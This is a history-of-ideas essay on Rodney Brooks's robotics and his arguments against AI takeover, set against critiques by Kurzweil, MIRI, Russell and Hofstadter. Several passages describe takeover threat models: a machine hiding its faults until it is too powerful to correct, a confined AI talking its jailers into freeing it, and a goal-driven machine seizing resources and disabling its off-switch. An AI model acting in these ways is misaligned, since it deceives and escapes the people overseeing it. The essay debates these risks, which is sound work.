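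The exploring layer gave the robot somewhere to go. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, this layer paused the wandering and looked for a corridor of free space. Brooks meant to use the cameras for this, but the vision program was unfinished, so he used sonar. The layer then replaced the random headings with ones towards the far end of the corridor. The robot took a detour when people walked in front of it but still reached its goal, even when it had to squeeze between obstacles.

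Sometimes a sonar error led the robot to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. It then drove towards the wall and stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. A few seconds later the exploring layer detected that the robot was idle and looked for another corridor, so the robot recovered without any of its programs identifying the error.

Brooks had designed the robot on the assumption that complicated behaviour does not need a complicated controller, because it may reflect complicated surroundings. The robot's behaviour fitted this assumption, since someone who saw it steer around a visitor might credit it with far more understanding than it had. But the evidence came from a few hours of wandering in a laboratory and a machine room. The robot hit nothing, though Brooks admitted that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". Of the eight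 levels of competence he had listed, Brooks had finished only avoiding and wandering and was still working on exploring. The levels he had not built included making maps, reasoning about particular objects and planning how to change the world, which are closer to what most people mean by intelligence. The tests showed that a machine can cross a room without a central model of it, but they could not show that a machine can reason about the room without one.

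Brooks later recalled that both referees advised against publishing the paper, but the editor, George Bekey, published it anyway. Gat writes that the design set off "a firestorm of interest" in autonomous robots. Baker (2008), in *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums*, credits Brooks's approach with leading to the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by his company iRobot.

### Why intelligence might need a body

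In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that researchers had based their model of thought on the design of computers, and that animal intelligence works in a completely different way. He wanted robots to be "situated" and "embodied". A situated robot responds through its sensors to the world as it is at that moment, and does not use abstract descriptions. An embodied robot has a physical body and experiences the world partly through the world's effects on that body. Deep Blue was neither, since it received chess positions as symbols and never had to see or move a piece. Brian Short, whose review of *Flesh and Machines* appears with Bortz's, quotes these definitions and Brooks's joke that research on abstract reasoning connects with the world only through researchers' conference papers.

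Some critics thought Brooks wanted robots to have no internal representation of the world. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of the debate, quotes his reply that this criticism was invalid. He had rejected traditional schemes, in which a robot keeps an objective model with one entry for each thing around it. His own robot stored a rough map of nearby obstacles, but no central program had to keep a complete model.

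Over the following years, Brooks moved from insect-like robots to human-like ones. His favourite, Genghis, had six legs and produced animal-like behaviour from a few dozen simple programs running in parallel. But if intelligence depends on the body, a robot that thinks like a person may need a body like a person's, so Brooks's group built Cog, a human-sized humanoid robot. When Cog heard a sound, its eyes jumped towards it and its head followed. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, Brooks said he had not expected people to find a system with so little inside it "eerily human".

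Cog's visitors, like the audiences who heard EMI's music, sensed a mind behind a fairly simple mechanism. Hofstadter had found this threatening, but Brooks was comfortable with it. In Salon's interview *Flesh, robots and God*, he said that people would eventually attribute real emotions to robots that act as if they have them. He also told an audience in 2007 that people project qualities onto robots that the machines "don't really deserve from a rational point of view", according to Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*.

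### The argument that there will be no "us" to replace

Reporters often asked Brooks whether clever robots would decide that people were useless and take over the world. Brooks (2000), in *People are Morphing into Machines*, answered that he had "recently come to realize that this will never happen". The word "recently" suggests that he had once been less sure. He did not say that robots would stay stupid or obedient. He said that there would be no people, in the present sense of the word, for them to take over from. Together with *Flesh and Machines*, his book of 2002, the essay gives an argument in five steps:

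1. People are biological machines.
2. Doctors and scientists have already begun to put machine parts into people and to alter their cells.
3. People will adopt these technologies widely.
4. Everyone will become a mixture of flesh and machine, so there will be no unmodified people for robots to replace.
5. The mixed people will stay a step ahead of the pure robots.

Brooks presented the claim that people are machines as the latest in a series of blows to human pride. Copernicus had moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin had made people a kind of animal. Many people now felt superior to machines because machines lack emotions. Brooks told Salon that Garry Kasparov, after losing to Deep Blue, had consoled himself that it had not enjoyed beating him. Brooks said that people, who have emotions, are themselves made of molecules that interact according to rules, so he saw no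 reason in principle why silicon and steel could not have emotions too. But in the book he suspected that living systems depend on some undiscovered principle, which he called "the juice". He also thought people might not be clever enough to build their equal, just as nobody expects a raccoon to build a robot raccoon.

The claim that a person is a machine supports the merger forecast less than it seems to, because people who believe in an immaterial soul can still accept a cochlear implant. The claim also gives more reason to fear robots, since if a person is a machine, another machine could in principle equal or surpass one. The rest of the argument therefore has to rule out a takeover.

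As evidence that the merger had begun, Brooks pointed to the thousands of deaf people who already heard through cochlear implants, which connect electronics directly to nerves. Surgeons had also started trials of retinal chips that gave blind people simple perceptions. He described seeing a colleague who had lost both legs step out of a lift at his laboratory. The colleague was "all human" from the knees up and a prototype robot from the knees down, with visible metal shafts, batteries and loose wires. Brooks also mentioned laser eye surgery and genetic therapies.

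All of this was true, but most of the examples restore an ability that a person has lost or never had. Giving healthy people new abilities is harder to justify, because they have more to lose from an operation, and it may also be much harder to do. In *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report on the singularity, John Horgan pointed out that surgeons must drill through the skull to place electrodes in the brain, which risks infection and damage. According to Andy Ross's abridgement of the report, Andrew Schwartz, who had taught monkeys to control robotic arms through brain chips, told Horgan that nobody knows how the brain encodes memories. Engineers can send sound to a nerve without knowing this, but they would need to know it to install knowledge in a brain.

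Brooks expected competition to overcome people's reluctance to get implants. He wrote that schools would soon have to stop children from switching on their Internet implants during the SAT, the American college entrance test, and that not long afterwards a child without an implant might have no chance. He told Salon that his children had rebelled by having their tongues pierced and that his grandchildren would do so by getting wireless implants. He granted that cultures would accept implants at different speeds, citing organ transplants, which were routine in the United States but unacceptable in Japan.

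Such competitive pressure is plausible only if an implant gives its owner a clear advantage over someone using the same technology outside the body. Vinge suggested in the 2008 report that a trained person with a good computer already looks very clever, and that a display in front of the eyes could add a kind of artificial intuition. Neither requires surgery. A quarter of a century after Brooks's forecast, experimental brain implants have let some paralysed people control computers, but implants are still mainly treatments for illness and disability, and children do not use them to access the Internet during exams.

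Even very wide adoption would leave some people unmodified, as Brooks's example of Japan suggests. Becoming part machine would not by itself protect anyone, since a woman with a cochlear implant can lose her job to a robot as easily as a neighbour without one. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks relied on the scale of the changes he expected. People would gain the power to redesign their bodies, including their genomes, as freely as engineers redesign machines. "We will be taking over from ourselves", he wrote, in a passage reproduced on the Stanford web page *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*. Bortz almost believed the book's forecasts of telepathy and telekinesis over the Internet.

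### Would merged people stay ahead?

Brooks thought that merged people would stay ahead of robots because they would put the same technologies into their own heads and bodies. A person who could use every component that a robot can would have all the robot's abilities and a human brain as well. But engineers can put a component into a robot as soon as it works, while a surgeon has to wait until somebody has shown that it is safe for people and found a way to connect it to neurons. Merged people would therefore get new components later than robots would.

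They would also have slow brains. Kurzweil estimated that the brain's electrochemical signals are ten million times slower than electronics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, calculated in 2007 that a mind running a million times faster than a human one could do a year's thinking every 31 seconds (Bailey, 2007, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*). A merged person who had to consult a biological brain before each decision could not keep up with such a mind. If the machine parts decided without waiting for the brain, the merged person might keep up, but it would be hard to say that the human part was still in control.

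If merged people kept up with superhuman machines, they would be superhuman themselves, and Vinge had listed close links between people and computers as one of four routes to the singularity. So even if Brooks's argument succeeds, it rules out only a takeover by pure robots. Anyone who refused an implant or could not afford one would still live among far more capable beings.

Brooks had another reason not to fear a takeover, one that did not depend on merger. He told Salon that engineers would build robots one after another over the next 20 to 40 years, keep the features people liked and put controls in "uppity robots". He thought a lone genius was as unlikely to build a monster as somebody was to build a Boeing 747 in the backyard. His argument depends on a robot's faults showing up while it is still weak enough for people to correct them. That is a reasonable expectation for vacuum cleaners,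 but less so for a machine clever enough to hide its faults. Vinge had already described such a machine in 1993, when he imagined a confined intelligence talking its jailers into freeing it.

### The exchange with Kurzweil

The merger forecast in *Flesh and Machines* resembled Kurzweil's, but the book was not about the singularity. Publishers Weekly's review described the book's subject as simple, cheap robots that do a few tasks well, and complained that it sometimes turned into an advertisement for iRobot's future products. Brooks disagreed with Moravec, who expected robots to succeed people and forecast in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) that they would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Brooks wrote that nobody needed to worry about "mere robots" taking over, because redesigned people would easily match them.

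Brooks disagreed with Kurzweil about how anyone would build a mind. He agreed that computers would match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades, but he objected that Kurzweil had no method for creating the software. He also thought Kurzweil neglected the hormones and neurotransmitters that bathe the brain, and the body's role in shaping thought.

Kurzweil replied in *Wired* in February 2002. He wrote that the software would come from reverse engineering the brain, and that Brooks had said little about this source of ideas. He argued that hormones and neurotransmitters should be easier to model than neurons because they carry relatively little information. Brooks, as a roboticist, should know that engineers can give a machine a body, he wrote. He added that a virtual body in a virtual world might also be enough. On "the juice", Kurzweil thought scientists already knew some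 of the missing principles, such as self-organization and massive parallelism, and would learn the rest from the brain.

Kurzweil's point about hormones is a good one if scientists already understand the process they want to simulate, but it does not help them find out what the process does, which was Brooks's worry. On software, Kurzweil had named a research programme that might produce a recipe, but he did not yet have the recipe. Large language models, the text-trained neural networks behind ChatGPT, later acquired broad abilities by a route neither man had described, without a body or a copy of the brain's wiring.

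Brooks and Kurzweil both held that people are machines, that other machines could think, and that people would take technology into their bodies. Kurzweil praised Brooks's replies to philosophers and scientists who denied that machines could have minds. According to Bailey, Kurzweil also expected no takeover by machines, because people would augment themselves until they were in effect superintelligent machines. Brooks was much more doubtful than Kurzweil about uploading. He told Salon that a person's consciousness might depend so closely on a particular brain that nobody would copy it in the next three or four hundred years.

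### A period, not an event

In September 2007 Brooks gave the opening talk, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", at the Singularity Institute's second summit, in San Francisco. He said he had not been involved with the institute before and had looked up its definition of the singularity, the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He accepted that this would happen. "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'", he told the audience, according to the partial transcript by goatchurch (2007), in *The Panasonic Professor*.

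Brooks mainly criticized the way people imagine the singularity. Hollywood, he said, takes the present world and adds one new thing, such as a superintelligent robot. According to Corwin's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), he said that the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in 1783 had no basis for predicting aircraft noise or crowded skies. He argued that by the time general intelligence arrived, many people would have neural implants and the world would be very different. "We will be long gone, but in a positive way", he said. The Associated Press report, reproduced in Rants from the Rookery's *I think I saw this movie* (2007), quotes him as saying that "who is us and who is them" would become a different sort of question.

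Brooks was also willing to extrapolate exponential curves. He proposed that $400 would buy an iPod with a capacity of

10 × 2^(year − 2003) gigabytes,

and forecast that by 2013 an iPod would hold the contents of the Library of Congress, and by 2020 every film ever made. The formula gives about 10,000 gigabytes for 2013. The largest iPod that Apple ever sold held 256.

Brooks applied the same reasoning to robots that steer themselves. A robot cart at Stanford in the late 1970s had taken six hours to travel 20 metres. In 2005 Stanford's car Stanley completed a desert race course of about 212 kilometres in roughly six hours. Brooks inferred that the distance had doubled every two years. His arithmetic is right, since 212 kilometres is about 10,600 times as far as 20 metres, which makes between 13 and 14 doublings in 27 years. But an exponential curve fits any two such points, so these two don't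 show whether the doubling was steady or would continue.

Brooks did say that governments should act now to settle, through the Geneva Conventions, whether robots may choose their own targets. A questioner then asked whether anyone should develop AI for the US government, which had bought iRobot's PackBots for its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Brooks answered that scientists had faced this problem since Leonardo da Vinci and that it was not specific to AI. goatchurch thought he was avoiding the question because his income depended on it. Whatever his motive, Brooks treated the danger from robots as a matter of how people would use them.

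Brooks (2008), in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, set out the same position for the *IEEE Spectrum* report. In *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, he sums up the essay in one line: "We are all machines, and in particular we are all robots." He believed that a machine built on the rules that govern the brain would have human-level intelligence, emotions and even consciousness, but he strongly suspected that nobody would build one before 2030. A machine with general intelligence would need at least the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Building one might take ten years or a hundred. He also allowed that some essential part of intelligence might not be computation, in which case engineers would first need a new theory.

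Brooks expected each generation of machines to be a little more intelligent than the last, under ordinary economic and social pressures, and rejected the idea of a sudden "big bang". Meanwhile, he expected people to turn themselves into mixtures of biology and technology, so he thought a merger was more likely to come before a separate superhuman intelligence than after it. Kurzweil and his colleagues, by Brooks's account, expected a machine with general intelligence within two or three decades, and some researchers expected an intelligence explosion to follow. Brooks called the singularitarians' arguments plausible but far from certain.

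Brooks gave good reasons to expect gradual progress up to human level, but he did not explain why progress would stay gradual once machines could design machines, which is when I. J. Good's intelligence explosion starts. Slow change could also be dangerous, because people could lose control over decades as well as overnight. Brooks relied on the merger to prevent this, and repeated that people would always be a step ahead of the machines.

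He was also less sure about accidental intelligence than his public statements suggest. At the 2007 summit he again compared it to building a 747 by accident in the backyard. But in the essay he wondered whether some general intelligence already existed unnoticed on Google's servers. He reported asking Peter Norvig of Google, who had seen nothing unexpected in the company's network. Vinge, who wrote the last article in the report, took up Brooks's suggestion that a singularity might happen without people noticing. He thought this most likely if humanity and its computer networks together became the superhuman intelligence. Vinge also accepted that Brooks's doubt about computation could be a "showstopper" if scientists were badly wrong about the nature of thought, but replied that research towards the singularity covered much more than formal computation.

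*IEEE Spectrum* also asked Hofstadter, who doubted that the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries and said that if it did, the highest form of sentient being on the planet would no longer be human. Brooks gave a much earlier possible date for human-level machines than Hofstadter did, and he was far more cheerful about them because he expected people to change too. In 2017 Brooks still referred readers to the 2008 report for his position on the singularity.

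## Brooks's arguments against the singularity and AI takeover, 2014 to 2017

In 2014 the idea that machines might displace people spread far beyond the audiences at singularity summits. Nick Bostrom, the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that such machines could wipe out humanity. Brooks had long told reporters that robots would not take over because people would merge with machines. This time he said instead that nobody was close to building a machine that could take over.

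### The reply to Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

Brooks posted his reply on the blog of his company Rethink Robotics on 10 November, according to *Some AI items* (2014). In the copy that appeared on Robohub the next day, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he tells readers to relax and calls it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people had mistaken rapid progress in deep learning, the part of AI that trains neural networks with many layers, for progress towards a machine with a will of its own. Such a network could find the cats in a set of videos, but it did not know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it did not want anything. A malevolent machine would have to want something and understand people well enough to act against them.

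He used his own robots to show how far away this was. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more intention than any other robot in the world. It starts work on a schedule, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer detect dirt in the suction system. But it treats a person like any other obstacle and does not know that houses exist. Rethink's factory robot, Baxter, stops and backs off when it bumps into someone, but it does not connect the person in its way with the person who trained it.

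Brooks expected the remaining work to take so long because other hard problems had taken a long time to solve. People had been flying aircraft for more than a century before Russ Tedrake and others got one to land on a branch like a bird. Faster computers had helped, but researchers also had to work out the mathematics of a stalling wing. A machine that could defeat people would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools more dexterous than human hands, and enough insight into people to outwit them. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than landing on a branch. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years.

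He also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 forecasts of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' forecasts did not differ from other people's, and a suspiciously large number of forecasts put the date 15 to 25 years after they were made. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. If so, his own "few hundred years" was also a guess, and he was inconsistent in calling the timescale "a completely open question" while telling people that they had centuries.

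### Seven errors

In September 2017 Brooks expanded these objections into a longer essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. A news report had just forecast that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years. It projected that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from a million to 50,000, although Brooks counted no robots in those jobs. He addressed forecasts of machines with general intelligence, the singularity, powerful machines that do not share human values, and machines that hate people. He thought seven errors led people to expect these things too soon, or to expect things that would never happen.

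The first error Brooks lists is overestimating a technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run, a pattern the futurist Roy Amara had described. Brooks's example is GPS. The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 so that its forces could place bombs precisely, and nearly cancelled the programme several times. The military did not generally trust GPS until the early 2000s. It now helps synchronize the electricity grid, guides aircraft and helps farmers decide which seed to plant where.

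Brooks thought people were overestimating AI in the short run, as they had in the 1960s and 1980s. But *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the version for *MIT Technology Review*, adds that people are probably also underestimating its long-term prospects. This would not reassure someone worried about the long term, because people who underestimate what AI will eventually do may also underestimate the harm it could cause.

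### Newton's iPhone

The second error is to imagine future AI as magic. Brooks asks his readers to picture Isaac Newton in the chapel of Trinity College with an iPhone. It plays a film of the English countryside and some church music, then shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton had explained how a prism splits light, but he would have no idea how the phone worked, so he could not tell what its limits were. He might assume that it would work forever, as a prism does, because he knew nothing about batteries. He might also wonder whether it could turn lead into gold.

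Brooks thought nobody knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), so nobody knew its limits, and some people wrote as if it had none. When he questioned the danger, they told him he did not understand how powerful AGI would be. He objected that no evidence could refute this claim, which made it a matter of faith.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who gives a future machine whatever power their story requires. But not knowing a machine's limits is no reason to think they are low. Newton could also have underestimated what was possible, by supposing that no object could let him talk instantly to someone on the other side of the world. And a machine with limited power would still be dangerous if it had more than people could resist. Someone can argue that a machine would have that much power by pointing to particular abilities, such as speed or skill at persuasion, without appealing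 to magic.

### Performance and competence

The third error Brooks described is mistaking performance for competence. When a person does one task well, other people can usually guess what else that person can do. A stranger who gives clear directions in a foreign city probably also knows how to pay for the bus. Brooks argued that people make the same kind of guess about machines and get it wrong.

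He had already made this argument in an Edge.org essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015). He pointed out that chess programs on ordinary laptops outranked every human player in history, yet could not explain to a learner why some kinds of move were good. He also discussed a program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The program had no knowledge of how a baby's parts fit together, so a grotesque collage of eyes and feet might have received the same label. The program would have been useless to a robot that had to find the baby in the room and change its diaper. He compared predicting imminent runaway AI from such programs to expecting warp drives after seeing a more efficient car engine.

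In 2017 Brooks used the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Someone who can describe the picture can also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether a person can eat one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of the time could not answer questions at all.

The fourth error, which Brooks calls "suitcase words", is a common cause of the third. Marvin Minsky coined the term for words that hold many meanings at once. "Learn", for example, covers both picking up a tune and finding one's way around a city, which probably involve different processes in the brain. When people read that a machine has learned something, they imagine it learned as a person would. Brooks's example is DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat a champion at Go in 2016. He wrote that AlphaGo, unlike a good human player, could not adapt to a small change in the rules.

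One reader objected that DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, had reached superhuman strength at each within 24 hours, and asked whether a small change of rules still mattered. Brooks replied that the program was still not learning as a person does. He was right, but a machine that can master new rules in a day has overcome most of the practical weakness he had described.

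Machines can now do a much broader range of tasks. Large language models answer all of Brooks's Frisbee questions easily, and many can do so from the photograph. They can also discuss why a chess move is good. In his remarks on the singularity, Brooks also wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Language models now write and correct programs much longer than a page. This matters for the intelligence explosion because Brooks had used the example to show how far machines were from being able to improve AI themselves.

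The distinction between performance and competence still holds. A language model can do something difficult and then fail at something that any person with the same skill would find easy, and answering questions about a baby does not enable a robot to change its diaper. But Brooks had also used the distinction to support a forecast. In 2015 he wrote that people were grossly overestimating what machines would be able to do "in the next few decades", and machines overcame several of the limits he listed in less than a decade. The distinction shows that a narrow success is poor evidence of general ability, but it gives no indication of how long general ability will take to achieve.

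### An exponential that stopped

"Exponentialism" is Brooks's fifth error and the one he thought most responsible for belief in the singularity. His example is the amount of storage in an iPod that cost about $400. It was 10 gigabytes in 2003, and then 20, 40, 80 and, in 2007, 160. These five figures fit a perfect exponential. Ten more doublings would have given, for 2017,

160 × 2¹⁰ = 163,840 gigabytes.

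The largest iPod on sale in 2017 held 128 gigabytes, less than the largest in 2007. The largest iPhone held 256 gigabytes and cost more than $400, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 640.

Brooks had extrapolated the iPod trend himself, at the 2007 summit and earlier. When he ran his laboratory at MIT, he used the iPod figures to persuade sponsors that computing was changing fast. *The Other Exponentials*, his 2004 column in MIT Technology Review, extends the trend for twenty years, to 20 million gigabytes in a pocket, when he had seen only one doubling. He wrote "Bring them on!" at the end of his list of other exponentials.

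Brooks gives three reasons why a seemingly exponential trend can fail. It may reach a physical limit, as he thought Moore's law was doing because transistors had become so small. Customers may stop wanting more, as with the iPod, whose 160 gigabytes were in his view enough for any reasonable person's music. Or the process may never have been exponential.

The example shows that even a perfect run of figures does not guarantee the next one, and that a trend may depend on buyers as much as on engineers. Storage technology kept improving after iPod capacity stopped growing in 2007, though more slowly. By 2017, $400 would buy a desktop hard disk of 8,000 gigabytes or more, at least fifty times the capacity of the 2007 iPod, which is equivalent to doubling in less than two years. People no longer needed a bigger iPod partly because they could stream music and films from other people's disks. A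 trend in AI would end in the same way only if its buyers had as much intelligence as they wanted, and that is much harder to achieve with intelligence than with songs.

Brooks thought AI belonged in the third group. Deep learning had taken thirty years to develop and nobody had predicted its success, so he called it "an isolated event" and saw no law for predicting when another would happen. This is a good argument against Kurzweil's method of deriving dates from smooth curves. But if major advances arrive without warning, the next one could come soon as easily as late, and Brooks has no better basis for expecting a long wait than Kurzweil has for his date of 2029.

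### Hollywood and the factory floor

The last two errors concern how AI will enter the world. Brooks had told the 2007 summit that Hollywood adds one new invention to an otherwise familiar world, and he later listed this as the sixth error. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. Brooks argued that superintelligent machines would not arrive as a surprise in an otherwise unchanged world, because less intelligent ones would come first. There would be annoying machines, then grumpy ones, then belligerent ones, before any that wanted to destroy humanity. People would gain experience with them and adjust both the machines and the world.

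This argument has the same weakness as Brooks's earlier remark that engineers would put controls in "uppity robots", because people learn nothing from a machine clever enough to behave well until it is powerful.

The seventh error is to expect new technology to spread quickly. Brooks's main example comes from factories, which control their machinery with devices introduced in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays. One large manufacturer told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paper clips commandeers the world's resources to make more of them. Brooks dismissed this as "a nutty fantasy" because factories change so slowly and people would have to rewire them by hand.

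Brooks has kept to this argument. In *The Myth Buster* (2025), an interview with *Newsweek*, he said that the Internet was supposed to switch to a new address system between 2001 and 2003, but more than half of its traffic still used the old one in 2024. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (summer 2026), he wrote that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that technologies that reshaped the economy took more than 50.

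Slow deployment makes a sudden takeover through factories and robots less plausible. But people could still lose control gradually, by handing machines one job after another over fifty years. People would have more chances to stop, but might not want to if each step was profitable.

### Would a distant danger still be a danger?

Most of Brooks's arguments concern timing. People who overestimate new technology, infer too much from one success, extrapolate trends too far and forget how slowly factories change will expect advanced AI too early. These mistakes have no bearing on what such a machine would do once it existed. Brooks addresses the danger in his arguments about magic and Hollywood, where he questions how powerful the machines would be and whether people would be ready for them.

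Brooks challenged the danger most directly when he discussed machines with the wrong values. He said nobody would ever build a program clever enough to subvert human society but unable to understand the harm it was doing. When one reader doubted this, Brooks explained that a machine would have to understand what people want in order to trick them into giving up what they need. The reader conceded the point but answered that the machine would still have no reason to care. Brooks replied to many of the comments on the essay, but not to that one. The reader was right that understanding and caring are different, since a fraudster may know exactly what a victim needs and take it anyway.

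Researchers who took the risk seriously had argued for years that a machine could be dangerous without being malevolent. They repeated the point in a 2014 debate on Edge.org, which began with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier compared belief in superintelligence to religion, as Brooks later did. The site's editor listed Brooks among the scientists who commented. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, answered several of the others in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). It argued that a machine whose only goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would do better with more computers and with nobody able to switch it off. The machine would therefore have a reason to take resources from people and disable them, even if it did not hate them. The same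 would be true of almost any goal. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise attributed the risk to people badly specifying the objectives of a system more intelligent than themselves and then deploying it, perhaps irreversibly. If they are right, the absence of malevolence that Brooks described in his 2014 essay would not protect people from AI.

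Brooks also compared advanced AI to horses. People have lived and worked with horses for thousands of years without a mathematical proof that horses are safe, even though they are stronger than people and have their own desires. But people could manage horses because people were cleverer, and Bostrom was writing about machines that would be cleverer than people.

On timing, MIRI disagreed with Brooks less than he might have expected. It said its argument did not depend on exponential curves or on an early date. It cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and thought later dates deserved more weight than that. It wanted people to start work on the safety problem because it expected a solution to take several decades. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Dafoe's co-author, later gave a timeline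 of about eighty years, as quoted in the Overcoming Bias review *Russell's Human Compatible*. The review interprets him as asking for only a few people to work on the problem.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Brooks said it would be "well over 100 years" before machines were recognizably as intelligent and conscious as people. He had no qualms about it because nobody, including Bostrom, could imagine what the world would be like by then. The economist Robin Hanson gave a similar timescale, within about a century if engineers manage to copy brains and two to four centuries if they do not. But he said that anyone without qualms about such a large change was not paying attention. Their disagreement about whether to worry therefore did not depend on when they expected human-level AI.

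A reader of Brooks's 2017 essay suggested that one could dismiss global warming with the same arguments. Brooks replied that scientists had long had data on global warming, whereas there was no evidence that superintelligent machines were even possible. He added that people can imagine any number of horrible futures, and would be "frozen by fears" if they took precautions against all of them.

That is a serious objection to spending heavily on a speculative danger, and it was stronger in 2017 than it is now. It is weaker against early safety research, which only a handful of people were doing in 2014 by the count of MIRI, which wanted much more of the best talent to go into it. Brooks's objection also assumes that evidence will arrive in time to act on. Russell had replied to the Edge sceptics with a story about Ernest Rutherford, who warned in September 1933 against expecting power from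 the transmutation of atoms. The next day Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's confidence that a technology is far off can be very weak evidence. It cannot show that AI will arrive suddenly, because people seldom retell the cases in which experts dismissed an invention and it never came.

### From merger to slow progress

Brooks concluded in both 2000 and 2017 that robots will not take over from people, but for different reasons. In 2000 he argued that people would become part machine and stay ahead of the robots. By 2017 his reason was that machines clever enough to take over were very far away, so people would have plenty of time to adapt. The earlier argument needs technology to advance quickly, at least inside the human body, whereas the later one needs it to advance slowly. Brooks's seventh error also counts against his earlier forecast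 that schools would soon have to stop children from using Internet implants in exams, because surgery on healthy people would surely spread at least as slowly as new wiring in a factory.

In 2008 Brooks thought a machine with general intelligence might take ten years or a hundred to build. By 2017 he was sure it would take more than a hundred, even though deep learning had since progressed faster than researchers expected. The two forecasts are not quite comparable, because in 2017 he rewrote the magazine's question to ask about machines as conscious as people. He also sounded less sure that smarter-than-human intelligence would ever exist. He had told the 2007 summit that it was a matter of "when", not "if", though the summit's definition could have included people with implants. He still believed that human-level machines were possible in principle, since people are machines, but he suspected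 that people might not be clever enough to build them.

The Hollywood argument shows the change most clearly. In both 2007 and 2017, Brooks argued that the world would be different by the time general intelligence arrived. His reason in 2007 was that many people would have neural implants, but by 2017 it was that there would be many other intelligent machines. The 2017 version mentions implants only in a list of ways the man in *Bicentennial Man* might have got the news, which includes "a direct neural connection to the Internet".

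Brooks does not say in these essays whether he still expects merger, and he seems not to have renewed or withdrawn the forecast since. The closest statement is in an undated interview with Joanne Pransky, reproduced in Afflictor's *Will It Be Directly In The Brain*. When she asked whether people would one day communicate with robots directly through the brain, he answered that nobody had invented the right interface yet and that he did not know what it would be. He has been more willing to disown his remark in Errol Morris's 1997 documentary that humans might not be necessary in a world of intelligent machines. Twenty years later, according to Afflictor's *Some People Remain Nervous About The Growing Role Of Robots*, he told the BBC that nobody could expect him to stand by something he had said during a long day of filming.

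In 2017 Brooks referred to the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* report in which he had forecast that people would merge with machines, which suggests that he had not rejected the idea. He may have stopped needing it, because if no machine will rival people for centuries, nobody has to explain how people will keep up. But this made his reassurance more vulnerable, because it now depended on progress staying slow, whereas merger was meant to protect people however clever the robots became.

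## Hofstadter from private alarm to public fear, 2014 to 2025

In May 2014, six months before Brooks told the public to relax about AI, Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that it terrified him. The meeting was private, and his articles over the next eight years were sceptical, showing how little the latest programs understood. Some of his fear was therefore years old when he began to talk about it in public in 2023, although he seemed to have changed his mind suddenly.

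### The meeting at Google

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis under Hofstadter, went with him to the meeting and described it in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had recently left Microsoft to help lead Google's work on machine intelligence, had gathered about twenty engineers to hear and talk with Hofstadter. Several said that reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when young had drawn them into AI. Then Hofstadter stood up and said, "I am terrified. Terrified." Mitchell took her longer quotations from an interview with him after the meeting, and writes that they match the content and tone of his talk.

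Hofstadter said AI had excited him in the 1970s partly because success was so remote. His opponents then were philosophers such as John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, who in his view thought a computer could never have a mind. He thought it could, but not in his lifetime or his children's. Chess first made him doubt this, and he now admitted that his 1979 guess about chess programs had been "dead wrong". The music program EMI had frightened him far more, and he called it the best example of what he feared about AI.

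Mitchell concluded that Hofstadter was afraid intelligence, creativity and perhaps even consciousness would be too easy to produce, not that machines would become too clever, too intrusive or malicious. If a small chip could trivialize minds like those of Chopin and Bach, he told her, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. This fear could come true without a machine harming anyone, because someone who believes that great music comes from a deep soul would lose that belief on learning that a simple program can write it.

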